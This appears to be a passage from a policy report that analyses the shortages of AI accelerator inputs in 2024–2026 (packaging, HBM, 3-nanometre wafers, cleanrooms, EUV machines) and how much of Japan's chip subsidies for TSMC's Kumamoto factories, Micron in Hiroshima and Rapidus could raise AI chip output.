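Packaging was the main limit on AI chip output in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, and the shortage eased. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for single quarters are less reliable than its annual totals. Its estimates of packaging demand and supply for the first quarter of 2025 were so close that demand exceeded supply in many runs of its simulation.

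Memory supply tightened as the packaging shortage eased, mainly because newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole HBM market doubled. Chinese companies had also been large buyers. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls took effect. The controls freed memory for American chip designers, whose demand grew fast enough to absorb it.

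Leading-edge logic became scarce in 2026 as nearly all the main accelerator families moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), forecast in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers that year and 86% in 2027. These figures are much higher than Epoch AI's 12% because they leave out the 5-nanometre lines and include the processors and networking chips that work alongside accelerators.

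AI companies could still take wafers from phone makers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI chips would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7, if there were enough memory and packaging. But this reserve is running out. If AI takes 86% of 3-nanometre capacity in 2027, AI chip output on that process can then grow only about as fast as the capacity does. That limit would come earlier than Dean expected.

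Memory makers can also use their ordinary DRAM lines to make HBM, but HBM takes about three times as many wafers for the same amount of memory, and the ratio is rising towards four. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free DRAM equal to almost 80% of the HBM that AI chips require in 2026. Because HBM takes more wafers, the lines that made this DRAM could supply only about a fifth to a quarter of the required HBM. Ordinary memory had also become about as profitable as HBM by early 2026, so memory makers had less reason to switch.

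Analysts disagreed about which input was scarcest in 2026. Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was tight but easing, and that TSMC was sizing its packaging lines to match its supply of 3-nanometre wafers. TrendForce, a market research firm based in Taiwan, described both 3-nanometre wafers and packaging as short in *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), and expected the packaging shortage to ease only slightly by 2027.

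Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* attributes the limit to HBM, and in particular to which suppliers' memory Nvidia approves. Every HBM product has to pass tests for a particular accelerator before Nvidia will buy it. In June 2026 Nvidia approved three suppliers for Rubin, but early estimates gave SK Hynix 60–70% of the orders. If all three suppliers had already sold out, approval can't be the whole explanation. Still, a new memory line adds nothing to AI chip output until its product passes.

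The disagreement arises partly because companies run short of different things. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million because of a packaging shortage. Long-term contracts tie wafers and memory to particular buyers, so one company's spare supply may not reach another that is short. World output can therefore be lower than the minimum rule gives for the industry as a whole.

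The rule also applies beyond the chip, because an accelerator needs a data centre and electricity, and an extra chip would sit unused where power is the limit. CNAS judges that power was the most common limit on AI companies' expansion in 2024 and 2025, and that chips overtook it in 2026. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025.

### Cleanrooms and EUV machines

A more basic shortage, of space in cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that hold a factory's machines, limits both logic and memory production. Chiam and colleagues say this is why TSMC could not simply start more 3-nanometre wafers, and they expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. Meanwhile, TSMC was getting more from its existing lines, partly by moving some production steps to other factories. CNAS reports that output on the 3-nanometre lines rose from about 70% of planned capacity in early 2025 to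 around or above 100% from late 2025, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance.

The cleanroom shortage results from investment decisions made about three years earlier. CNAS found that TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on capital investment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though spending on AI chips surged after the release of ChatGPT. Chipmakers had built too much after the pandemic, when customers placed duplicate orders to secure supply. Memory companies were also losing money. The industry had more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s but has three main ones today, and the survivors are wary of expanding too fast. Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI would last.

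This history suggests that public money could have done more in 2023, when governments could have shared the risk of weak demand, than in 2026, when companies were already investing heavily.

Chip factories need EUV machines as well as cleanrooms, and estimates of how many ASML can deliver vary in quality. *Chips or energy* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of a technology talk show, gives a rough figure of 50 a year. If that is about right, the new leading-edge logic and memory factories all compete for the same 50 machines each year. A subsidy that helps one factory buy a machine then leaves one fewer for the others, unless the money also leads ASML and its suppliers to make more.

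Both SemiAnalysis and CNAS point to cleanrooms as the limit on output in 2026. Machines could become the limit once the buildings now under construction are ready. Better use of existing machines would ease that limit. For example, TSMC's main 3-nanometre process needs far fewer EUV steps than the first version did, so each EUV machine can process more wafers.

### How long the shortage may last

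Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in autumn 2026. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, notes that leaders of most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can buy. Output was nonetheless rising fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs by Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply them, grew by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

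The forecasts from the first half of 2026 range from months to years:

| Forecaster | Part of the supply chain | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's chairman, as reported by CNAS | Leading-edge logic | Supply meets demand no earlier than 2027 |
| Chiam and colleagues | 3-nanometre wafers | Until about early 2028 |
| TrendForce | Advanced packaging | Slight easing by 2027 |
| Epoch AI | HBM | Through 2027 |
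| SK Hynix's chief executive, as reported by CNAS | Memory | Possibly until 2030 |

Micron's chief executive expected supply to remain "substantially short" of demand for the foreseeable future. Memory makers benefit from such predictions, because customers who expect a long shortage accept higher prices and sign longer contracts. But customers are also acting as if the shortage will last. CNAS reports that they have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, along with all the capacity of an Arizona factory that TSMC had not yet begun to build.

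### How fast AI compute is growing

AI compute has grown rapidly despite shortages. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its quarter in July 2026.

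Epoch AI's earlier and better-known figure is growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI presented it as the growth of total available computing capacity, but calculated it by fitting a trend to quarterly sales, as it did for the newer figure. The two differ because the older trend starts in 2022 and includes the 2023 surge, so it is a poor guide to growth after 2024.

The older trend's data also cover only Nvidia and Google before 2024, when AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter. Their sudden appearance would exaggerate the growth somewhat, because they account for about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024 in Epoch AI's own table. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because the three companies made less than 10% of AI chips at the start of that year.

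The total stock of AI compute can grow faster than sales for a while after sales growth slows. If sales had grown sixfold a year until the end of 2023 and 2.5-fold a year after that, the stock would have grown about 3.9-fold in 2024, 2.9-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026, gradually approaching the growth rate of sales. This fits the estimated tripling of the stock in 2025 and Epoch AI's estimate in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

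Better chips account for part of this growth. Epoch AI finds that the performance of new AI chips has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Dividing 2.5 by 1.6 leaves growth of about 1.6-fold a year in the number of chips, close to the 1.65 that Dean derived from packaging and memory. The comparison is rough because the performance figure describes newly released designs, not the average chip sold.

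At this growth rate, a fixed amount of new capacity quickly matters less. A factory able to supply 5% of today's accelerators would supply less than 1% four years later if the number of chips kept growing 1.6-fold a year, or about 2% if shortages of logic cut that growth to 1.25-fold a year.

### Where public money would have to go

To raise AI chip output, extra public money would have to pay for cleanrooms and machines that make either 3- and 2-nanometre logic or the DRAM that goes into HBM. Funding only one would help until the other became the limit, and in 2026 the two limits were close to each other. Subsidies for packaging would raise output mainly if TSMC and its contractors stopped keeping up, and they have been able to add packaging lines faster than logic factories.

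Governments could increase the number of EUV machines, rather than move them between factories, by supporting ASML's suppliers or by placing firm orders early enough for ASML to expand. Some of those suppliers might be in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan.

Because a new factory takes three to five years to reach full volume, the value of a project started in late 2026 depends on how long the shortages last. If memory remains scarce until 2030, as SK Hynix's chief executive thinks possible, a subsidised HBM factory would open while its output was still needed. If supply catches up with demand in 2027 or 2028, the same factory could open during a glut, and other companies might cancel their own expansions in response.

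## Japan's chip package and the TSMC factories in Kumamoto

Japan's government subsidizes both parts that ran short in 2026, leading-edge logic and the DRAM that goes into HBM. But until October 2026, about two-thirds of the money it had approved for factories was for other chips. Its budgets and factory approvals are detailed enough to trace most of the factory money to particular production lines.

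### How the law works

Japan subsidises chip factories under a law written for mobile networks, usually called the 5G Promotion Act. Parliament extended the law to chip factories by amending it together with the law that governs the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public agency that funds industrial research. The changes took effect on 1 March 2022, according to *半導体政策の動向* (2025), a chip policy briefing from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

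A chipmaker submits a plan to METI, and if the minister certifies it, the company can apply to NEDO for a grant from a dedicated fund. The grant covers at most half the cost, according to NEDO's outline of the fund, *特定半導体基金事業*. NEDO's *Specified Semiconductor Funding Program* explains that the agency approves a sum, then pays after the company reports on what it has done.

Because the grant is paid last, the company has to finance the work itself until then, so the grant is worth somewhat less than its face value. If NEDO paid 100 billion yen two years after the company spent its own money, and the company's cost of capital was 5%, the grant equivalent would be about 91 billion yen.

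Companies can also ask for interest subsidies and for state loans passed on through another lender. TSMC requested both, plus a grant, for its second factory. In return, every certified company must keep producing for at least ten years. Since May 2025, METI has had to consult outside experts before approving a plan and every year afterward, and companies have to revise their plans when the market changes.

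### The 10 trillion yen frame

In November 2024 Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, pledged more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. He hoped it would draw more than 50 trillion yen of public and private investment over ten years, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. The pledge came on top of about 4 trillion yen that the government had already set aside in supplementary budgets: 774 billion yen for fiscal 2021, 1.30 trillion for 2022 and 1.99 trillion for 2023 (METI, 2025).

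The 10 trillion yen is a seven-year plan, and parliament still has to approve the money each year. METI's *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), slides for an expert committee, puts the amount budgeted so far at 3.29 trillion yen, about a third of the total in three of the seven fiscal years. This includes the fiscal 2026 budget, which was still a draft in April and has since passed. Reaching 10 trillion would take about 1.7 trillion yen in each of the remaining four years, unless the government also counts loans it guarantees.

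The budget lines fall into these groups:

| Purpose | Budgeted, fiscal 2024–26 (billion yen) | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Research under the "post-5G" programme, much of it at Rapidus | 1,981 | Mostly research contracts |
| Factories for advanced chips | 471 | Grants |
| AI models for robots and other machines | 387 | Research funding |
| Shares in Rapidus | 250 | Equity |
| Chip design and manufacturing facilities | 131 | Support for facilities |
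| Energy-saving chips, chips for AI on devices, and a study | 67 | Research funding |

Rapidus is Japan's state-funded 2-nanometre chipmaker. Equity makes up about 8% of the total, and nearly all the rest is grants and research funding. The list includes no loans or guarantees, although METI plans to guarantee part of the more than 2 trillion yen it wants private banks to lend Rapidus. A guarantee costs the budget little unless the borrower defaults. If METI counts the full value of guaranteed loans towards the 10 trillion yen frame, the frame's grant equivalent will be well below 10 trillion yen.

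About 775 billion yen, or 24% of the money budgeted, comes from the government's green transformation programme, which it finances with bonds that future carbon charges are meant to repay. More than half of the total came through supplementary budgets, which are passed partway through the fiscal year. Chipmakers planning a factory five years ahead can't rely on such budgets as they can on a tax credit written into law. For fiscal 2026, METI instead put 1.24 trillion yen into the ordinary budget.

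Much less is known about payments. A government agency has paid the equity in full, putting 100 billion yen into Rapidus in February 2026 and another 150 billion in June, according to METI's *第９回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), slides from the committee's next meeting. For factories, the published sums are maximum subsidies, and NEDO pays only after the companies report.

The fiscal 2027 request includes money for TSMC's second factory in Kumamoto, but press reports have not given the amount. METI also plans to give Rapidus about 300 billion yen for research that year, roughly half the fiscal 2026 figure.

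### The first Kumamoto factory

TSMC runs its factories in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, through a subsidiary called JASM (Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing). Sony, Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso own small stakes. METI certified the first factory on 17 June 2022 for 55,000 wafers a month on 22/28-nanometre and 12/16-nanometre processes, according to its summary of the plan, *特定半導体生産施設整備等計画の概要* (2022). TSMC put the investment at about $8.6 billion, and METI approved up to 476 billion yen in subsidies. Shipments began in December 2024.

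None of these processes can make a competitive AI accelerator. Japan wanted chips for its car and electronics companies, and the factory mainly supplies the automotive and industrial sectors. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Upgrade Kumamoto 2nd Plant to 3nm* (2026) reported that weak orders for automotive chips were hurting TSMC's Japanese operations.

In October 2026 METI approved a smaller plan for the factory. The factory will drop the 12/16-nanometre lines and make 45,000 wafers a month at 22–28 nanometres, according to *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) from Taiwan's Central News Agency. Accounts of the change mention no cut in the 476 billion yen subsidy. The reduction does not affect the supply of AI chips.

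### The second factory: from 48,000 wafers to 6,000

METI certified the second factory on 24 February 2024. METI's *特定半導体生産施設整備等計画の概要* (2024) gives its capacity as 48,000 wafers a month at 6 and 12 nanometres. Another 15,000 a month at 40 nanometres did not qualify for a subsidy. TSMC expected to spend $13.9 billion, of which $12.2 billion was eligible, and METI approved a subsidy of up to 732 billion yen. TSMC expected to ship the first chips in the last quarter of 2027, mostly to Japanese customers. The 6-nanometre lines could have made supporting dies for some accelerators, but not the 3- to 5-nanometre dies that do the calculations.

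TSMC changed the plan on 5 February 2026, when C.C. Wei told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that the factory would instead make 3-nanometre chips, the first to be produced in Japan. TSMC attributed the switch to "strong demand driven by AI" in a statement quoted in Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy* (2026). The building was already under construction, but TSMC had not yet installed the production machines, so it could change the process without throwing much away.

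Two governments then had to approve the change. Taiwan's economy ministry approved it at the end of March, for 15,000 wafers a month, Tseng reported for the news site Focus Taiwan. Reuters' *TSMC plans 3-nanometre chip production launch in Japan in 2028* (2026) cites the Taiwanese filing, under which TSMC plans to install equipment and start mass production in 2028.

METI approved the plan on 16 October 2026, but only for 6,000 wafers a month, with production starting in December 2028. The ministry expects investment of 1.70 trillion yen ($10.8 billion) and will contribute 645.1 billion yen, according to a report by the Japanese agency Kyodo cited in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos. Central News Agency describes the approved plan as a first phase, which TSMC intends to expand if the government provides more support. The 15,000 wafers in the Taiwanese approval may therefore be the capacity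 of the completed project, and the 6,000 the part that Japan has so far agreed to subsidise.

Across both factories, planned capacity on the subsidised processes has fallen from 103,000 wafers a month to 51,000. Planned leading-edge capacity has risen from zero to 6,000 wafers a month, about 4–5% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in late 2025.

### What the subsidy buys

The subsidy covers 645.1 billion yen of the 1.70 trillion yen investment, or about 38%. This is about 108 million yen of subsidy for each of the 6,000 wafers of monthly capacity.

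| Plan | Process | Wafers per month | Investment | Maximum subsidy | Subsidy per wafer of monthly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First factory, 2022 | 12–28 nm | 55,000 | $8.6 billion | 476 billion yen | 8.7 million yen |
| First factory, 2026 | 22–28 nm | 45,000 | Not reported | 476 billion yen, if unchanged | 10.6 million yen |
| Second factory, 2024 | 6 and 12 nm | 48,000 | $12.2 billion | 732 billion yen | 15.3 million yen |
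| Second factory, 2026, first phase | 3 nm | 6,000 | $10.8 billion | 645.1 billion yen | 107.5 million yen |

A 3-nanometre wafer takes more processing steps and more expensive machines, but that alone doesn't explain a sevenfold increase. The first phase in Kumamoto looks expensive even compared with factories using newer technology. METI's April slides cite press reports that TSMC plans three 2-nanometre factories in Tainan for about NT$900 billion (roughly $29 billion), with a combined capacity of perhaps 45,000–60,000 wafers a month. That is $0.5–0.6 million per wafer of monthly capacity, compared with $1.8 million for the first phase in Kumamoto, where the Japanese subsidy alone comes to almost $0.7 million. The Tainan figures are estimates and may leave out some equipment.

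The most likely explanation is that the first phase's cost includes a building meant for a much bigger factory. Jawa Pos reports that total investment could exceed $15.7 billion with enough government support. If that is the cost of reaching 15,000 wafers a month, the extra 9,000 would cost about $4.9 billion, or $0.54 million each, similar to the cost in Tainan. But neither the ministry nor TSMC has publicly tied the $15.7 billion to the 15,000 wafers, so the match may be a coincidence.

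The subsidy looks less extreme when spread over ten years of production. A factory making 6,000 wafers a month for ten years, the minimum METI has required of other certified plants, would produce 720,000 wafers. The subsidy would then be about 900,000 yen ($5,700) per wafer, compared with a selling price of around $20,000. If NEDO paid two years after TSMC spent the money, the grant would be worth about 585 billion yen to TSMC, or 34% of the investment, at the same 5% cost of capital as before.

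### How the 645 billion fits with the 732 billion

The new subsidy figure appears to replace the old one, because October's decision revised an existing plan for the same building and NEDO can pay no more than half the cost. Together, the two sums would be 1.38 trillion yen, or 81% of the investment. The subsidy has therefore fallen by about 87 billion yen, and the planned number of wafers by 87.5%.

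NEDO's fund also suggests why METI needs more money in fiscal 2027. Parliament has put 2.17 trillion yen into the fund in four instalments. By September 2025 METI had approved seven plans, whose maximum subsidies, listed in METI (2025), add up to 2.16 trillion yen. That left only about 6 billion yen, or about 93 billion after the cut in TSMC's award. If METI paid for 38% of a $15.7 billion project, the total subsidy would be about 940 billion yen at October's exchange rate, roughly 290 billion more than it has approved. Covering that would take about 200 billion yen of new money. This is only an estimate of what a full expansion would need, since METI might offer a different rate.

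### Does the condition show that the subsidy adds output?

In a post on X reported in ANI's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor manufacturing at second Japan factory*, TSMC said it would invest in phases as demand grew, and that it would proceed on the premise of government support. This is better evidence than most subsidies have that public money leads to additional investment. TSMC has a specific expansion in mind, a government has to decide whether to pay for it, and both sides say the size of the factory depends on that decision.

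But TSMC would have good reason to say this even if it meant to expand anyway. It was negotiating, and admitting that it would build without a subsidy would have weakened its case for one. The first-phase subsidy, worth about $4.1 billion, is also small for TSMC. It equals around sixteen days of profit at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when the company earned a net profit of $23.86 billion.

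The order of events also doesn't show whether TSMC chose to make 3-nanometre chips in Kumamoto for commercial reasons alone. TSMC announced the plan before Japan had agreed to any extra money, and Jiji Press' *TSMC to Mass-Produce 3-Nanometer Chips in Kumamoto* (2026) reported that the government would consider further aid. But TSMC already had approval for up to 732 billion yen, and Asia News Network's *Taiwan’s TSMC to produce 3-nanometer semiconductors in Japan; PM Takaichi pledges support* (2026) reported that Takaichi promised support when she met the company's executives.

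Even if TSMC is sincere, the condition concerns only capacity in Japan, whereas additionality depends on capacity worldwide. If Kumamoto costs more than Tainan, the company can reasonably ask Japan to pay the difference. Without the money, it might install the same EUV machines in Taiwan or Arizona, and world output would be about the same. If TSMC had no room for those machines elsewhere until a year later, the subsidy would add one year's production, or 72,000 wafers for the first phase. The factory's whole output counts as additional only if TSMC would never have added the capacity anywhere.

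The best argument that Japan's money has added leading-edge output is based on the original award, which was for 6- and 12-nanometre chips. TSMC planned the Kumamoto factory for that award in early 2024, when it was investing less than it had in 2022. By 2026 cleanroom space was the main limit on 3-nanometre production, and TSMC could adapt the unfinished factory. If the subsidy persuaded TSMC to start building it, Japan accidentally paid for space that the industry later lacked. But the builders and money might otherwise have gone to another TSMC site, and chips from Kumamoto will not arrive until the end of 2028, by which time Chiam and colleagues expect the 3-nanometre wafer shortage to be over.

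### Micron in Hiroshima

Micron, one of the three companies that make HBM, produces DRAM at Higashihiroshima in western Japan. METI has approved three subsidies for it, each covering a third of the investment:

| Approved | Product | Investment | Maximum subsidy | Wafers per month | First shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 1β DRAM | 139 billion yen | 46.5 billion yen | 40,000 | Mid-2023 |
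| October 2023 | 1γ DRAM, made with EUV | 500 billion yen | 167 billion yen | 40,000 | December 2025 to February 2026 |
| September 2025 | Next-generation DRAM | 1.5 trillion yen | 500 billion yen | 40,000 | June to August 2028 |

The Greek letters stand for successive generations of DRAM technology. The three capacities probably should not be added together, because the 2022 project was probably an upgrade of existing lines, which raises the memory on each wafer without adding wafers. That project cost only 3.5 million yen for each wafer of monthly capacity, less than a tenth as much as the 2025 project. The much higher cost of the 2025 project would fit new capacity better, but newer machines account for part of the difference.

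Any of these lines could supply DRAM for HBM, but METI doesn't describe the subsidies as HBM projects. A June 2025 METI overview lists cars, medical devices, infrastructure, data centres and 5G among the uses of 1γ DRAM, along with generative AI. Micron will decide how to divide its output. Ordinary DRAM was about as profitable as HBM in early 2026, so the company had no strong reason to put every wafer into HBM.

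The 167 billion yen award was the best timed of the three. METI approved it in October 2023, when memory makers were losing money and cutting investment, and the lines were due to start shipping just as memory supply became very tight. Even without the subsidy, Micron might have introduced 1γ DRAM on a similar schedule to keep up with Samsung and SK Hynix, perhaps at another factory.

The case that the 500 billion yen award added output is weaker. By September 2025, AI chip designers were buying almost all the world's HBM, and suppliers could expect to sell whatever they made. The new lines are due only in mid-2028, when the memory shortage may already be over. The award also used up nearly all the 471 billion yen that parliament had budgeted for chip factories in late 2024. That money was the first instalment for factories under the 10 trillion yen frame, and none of it was left for leading-edge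 logic.

### Packaging

Japan spends much less on packaging, and the largest sums go to research. METI has approved up to 180.5 billion yen for packaging work at Rapidus in fiscal 2024–25 and another 117.4 billion for fiscal 2026, according to its *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026). The research includes work on interposers, but Rapidus would have to turn it into a production line and find customers before affecting AI chip supply.

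METI also subsidises the Japanese companies Ibiden and Shinko to make package substrates, the small boards beneath the interposer. Accelerators need substrates too, but these have not been among the main shortages.

TSMC has had a packaging research centre in Japan since 2021. Wang (2026) writes in *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* that the company is deepening its packaging work there, alongside chip design and image sensors. Without a large packaging plant in Japan, dies from Kumamoto would probably go to Taiwan or elsewhere for assembly and compete with other accelerators for the same CoWoS lines.

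### Which money can reach AI accelerators

Of the factory money that METI has approved, about 65% now goes to lines that could make parts for AI accelerators:

| Factories | Maximum subsidy (billion yen) | Can the output reach AI accelerators? |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, second Kumamoto factory | 645 | Yes, as 3-nanometre logic |
| Micron, Hiroshima | 713 | Yes, if Micron uses the DRAM for HBM |
| TSMC, first Kumamoto factory | 476 | No |
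| Kioxia, two flash-memory projects | 243 | No |

Kioxia is a Japanese maker of flash memory, which stores data in phones, computers and data centres. AI data centres use a lot of it, but it is not part of the accelerator package.

Before the October decision the share was 33%, because TSMC still planned to make 6- and 12-nanometre chips at its second factory. TSMC changed the plan in response to AI demand, which left METI with a better-targeted subsidy than the one it had designed. Both percentages are upper limits, because phone and computer companies also buy 3-nanometre chips and some of the DRAM will go into cars.

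The share is lower for the package as a whole. Parliament has budgeted about 7.2 trillion yen for chips and AI since fiscal 2021, counting both the earlier funds and the new frame but not money carried over. The TSMC and Micron awards for chips that could go into accelerators come to 1.36 trillion yen, or about 19%. Rapidus accounts for another 2.6 trillion in approved research money and equity, which can add AI chips only if the company mass-produces 2-nanometre chips that AI companies want. The remaining 3.2 trillion or so covers older logic, flash memory, power chips, equipment and materials, as well as money not yet assigned to a project. It also includes the 387 billion yen for AI models, which increases the demand for accelerators but not the supply.

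The rest of the frame may shift further away from data-centre chips. According to a draft roadmap in METI's April slides, policy so far has concentrated on advanced logic and memory for data centres. The roadmap proposes giving more attention to chips inside robots, cars and factory equipment. METI still plans to support leading-edge manufacturing, but many of the sensors and controllers these machines need come from older production lines like those at the first Kumamoto factory.

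## Rapidus, Japan's state-funded 2-nanometre chipmaker

Rapidus is a Japanese company set up in 2022 to make 2-nanometre logic chips for other firms. The government's investments and approved funding for it total about 2.6 trillion yen, nearly twice what the government has awarded TSMC and Micron for chips that could go into AI accelerators. Almost all of Rapidus's money has come from the state, although the company had never made a chip, whereas the state covers about 38% of the cost of a factory that an experienced company is building in Kumamoto. Without the subsidy, Japan would have no comparable factory, but Rapidus has yet to start commercial production, and in December 2026 it postponed its AI chips.

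### IBM's process in a Hokkaido factory

Fourteen individuals founded Rapidus, and eight Japanese companies, including NTT and Sony, then bought shares, according to Central News Agency's *Rapidus拚2奈米製程 4月試產盼7月底前出貨樣本* (2025). Rapidus had no manufacturing process of its own, and IBM agreed to develop one with it, based on work at IBM's research laboratory in Albany, New York. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers there for training, and half of them were back in Japan by June 2025, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *Rapidus’ 2nm Chip Mass Production ‘Progressing as Expected’* (2025). The partners extended the agreement to packaging in June 2024, and IBM (2024) announced the extension as a way to set up mass production. The Belgian research centre imec helps Rapidus with EUV patterning.

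IBM's help saved Rapidus years of research, but IBM couldn't pass on recent experience of mass production because it no longer runs any chip factories (Heise, *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*). Rapidus has to learn for itself how to make the process work thousands of times a day.

The factory, IIM-1, is in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and had connected more than 200 machines by June 2025, according to a company statement on the industry website Design & Reuse. The pilot line, a small production line for testing the process, started in April 2025, 19 months after groundbreaking. That is quick for a new site, though a pilot line needs far fewer machines than a full factory.

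### One wafer at a time

Chip factories usually move wafers in sets, and some machines, such as furnaces and cleaning baths, treat many wafers at once. TSMC and Samsung use batches because they fill orders for tens of thousands of wafers and want to keep expensive machines busy. The drawback is that wafers must wait until a batch is full.

Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step and to move them between machines with a new transport system. In a hypothetical example, a furnace treats 100 wafers in five hours, while a single-wafer machine takes ten minutes per wafer. A test wafer would be ready in ten minutes instead of five hours, but 100 wafers would take one machine almost 17 hours, so the factory would need four single-wafer machines to keep up with one furnace.

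The method therefore suits small orders and experiments. Engineers can also learn more from it, because they can change a setting after each wafer and see the result before the next one. Rapidus intends to collect measurements throughout the line and use them to trace faults, according to a statement on Plant Automation Technology. This could be very valuable to a newcomer trying to raise its yield. Jacobs (2026) writes in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans* that it is an open question whether the method is economical at large volumes. Leading AI accelerators sell in the millions, so they are a poor match for a method that gives up throughput, but a company designing a custom chip might pay extra to get it a few months sooner.

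### Where the money comes from

Rapidus expects to invest about 7 trillion yen (roughly $45 billion), up from an earlier estimate of about 5 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). A plan METI published assigns just over 4 trillion to the 2-nanometre generation, with about 2.6 trillion for research and 1.6 trillion for production equipment. At least 3 trillion more would go to 1.4-nanometre chips and later generations.

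| Fiscal year (from April) | Research commissions, maximum (billion yen) | State equity (billion yen) | Private equity (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70 | – | – |
| 2023 | 260 | – | – |
| 2024 | 590 | – | – |
| 2025 | 802.5 | 100 | 167.6 |
| 2026 | 631.5 | 150 | – |
| 2027 (planned) | About 300 | 150 | Not fixed |
| 2028 (planned) | Not decided | 150 | Not fixed |
| 2029 (planned) | Not decided | 100 | Not fixed |

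The commissions approved so far total 2.35 trillion yen, or about $15 billion. About 13% is for packaging and the rest is for making the chips. Under a commission, the state pays the full cost of the agreed research, whereas the factory grants cover only part of a project's cost. METI sets a spending ceiling for each year after outside experts review the previous year's work. It has not published how much of each ceiling Rapidus has spent.

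Thirty-two companies, including Toyota, SoftBank, Canon and Fujitsu, invested 167.6 billion yen of equity in Rapidus in February 2026, more than the 130 billion METI had expected. Rapidus's capital reached 424.95 billion yen after the state's second investment in June, according to 3D InCites (2026). That total implies that the founders and the first eight companies had invested only about 7 billion. Private investors have therefore supplied around 6% of all the money approved or invested.

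That share would have to rise a great deal. METI wants private companies to invest about 1 trillion yen and banks to lend more than 2 trillion, some of it with state guarantees. Together with the commissions and state equity in the table, that makes about 6.3 trillion yen. The remaining 0.7 trillion or so could come from Rapidus's sales or further loans. If the plan succeeded, direct state money would cover a little under half of the 7 trillion.

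### Equity first, then loans

The Japanese government plans to invest another 400 billion yen of equity in Rapidus to raise the company's equity ratio and make banks more willing to lend, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 400 B. Yen More in Rapidus*. The equity ratio is the share of a company's assets funded by shareholders rather than lenders. Shareholders lose their money first, so a higher ratio means the company can lose more before its banks lose money.

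If Rapidus borrowed 2 trillion yen on its present capital, shareholders would have provided about 18% of its combined equity and debt. The extra 400 billion yen would raise this to 29%, and also reaching the target for private equity would raise it to about 45%. The actual ratios would be lower because early losses use up capital. Rapidus does not expect its operations to generate net cash until around fiscal 2029, so for the first few years it would have to pay interest out of investors' capital.

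METI is also considering guaranteeing 550 billion yen of loans against unforeseeable changes in the market, according to ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026). If a guarantee cut the interest rate on a five-year loan of that size from 12% to 2%, its grant equivalent would be about 200 billion yen. But a guarantee limited to market changes might not pay out if Rapidus failed to make the chips, which may be the larger worry for a bank.

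The state's equity investment has made it the largest shareholder, with 11.5% of the votes. Most of its shares carry no votes because, METI says, it does not want to interfere with management. The state also holds "golden shares", which allow it to veto major decisions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*. If Rapidus gets into financial difficulty, the state can convert its non-voting shares into voting ones. In February, conversion would have given it up to 40% of the votes (Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026)). The June investment raised that limit to 60%, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt invests more in chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). The minister must also approve any change to the business plan.

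These powers let the state take control of a failing company, but it seems less likely to let one fail. The Japan Times' *Japan to support Rapidus even if it delays goal, chip czar says* (2024) reported that Daishiro Yamagiwa, who leads the ruling party's group on chips, said in December 2024 that a delay until 2028 "won't matter to us". Such a promise reassures lenders and customers but also reduces the pressure to meet deadlines.

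### From working transistors to missing memory cells

Rapidus made its first working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025. They use a gate-all-around design, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all four sides instead of three, so less current leaks. Their performance fell short of expectations at first, according to TrendForce, and Rapidus began to improve it around September. In December 2025, Rapidus released an early version of its process design kit, the factory's rules for chip designers.

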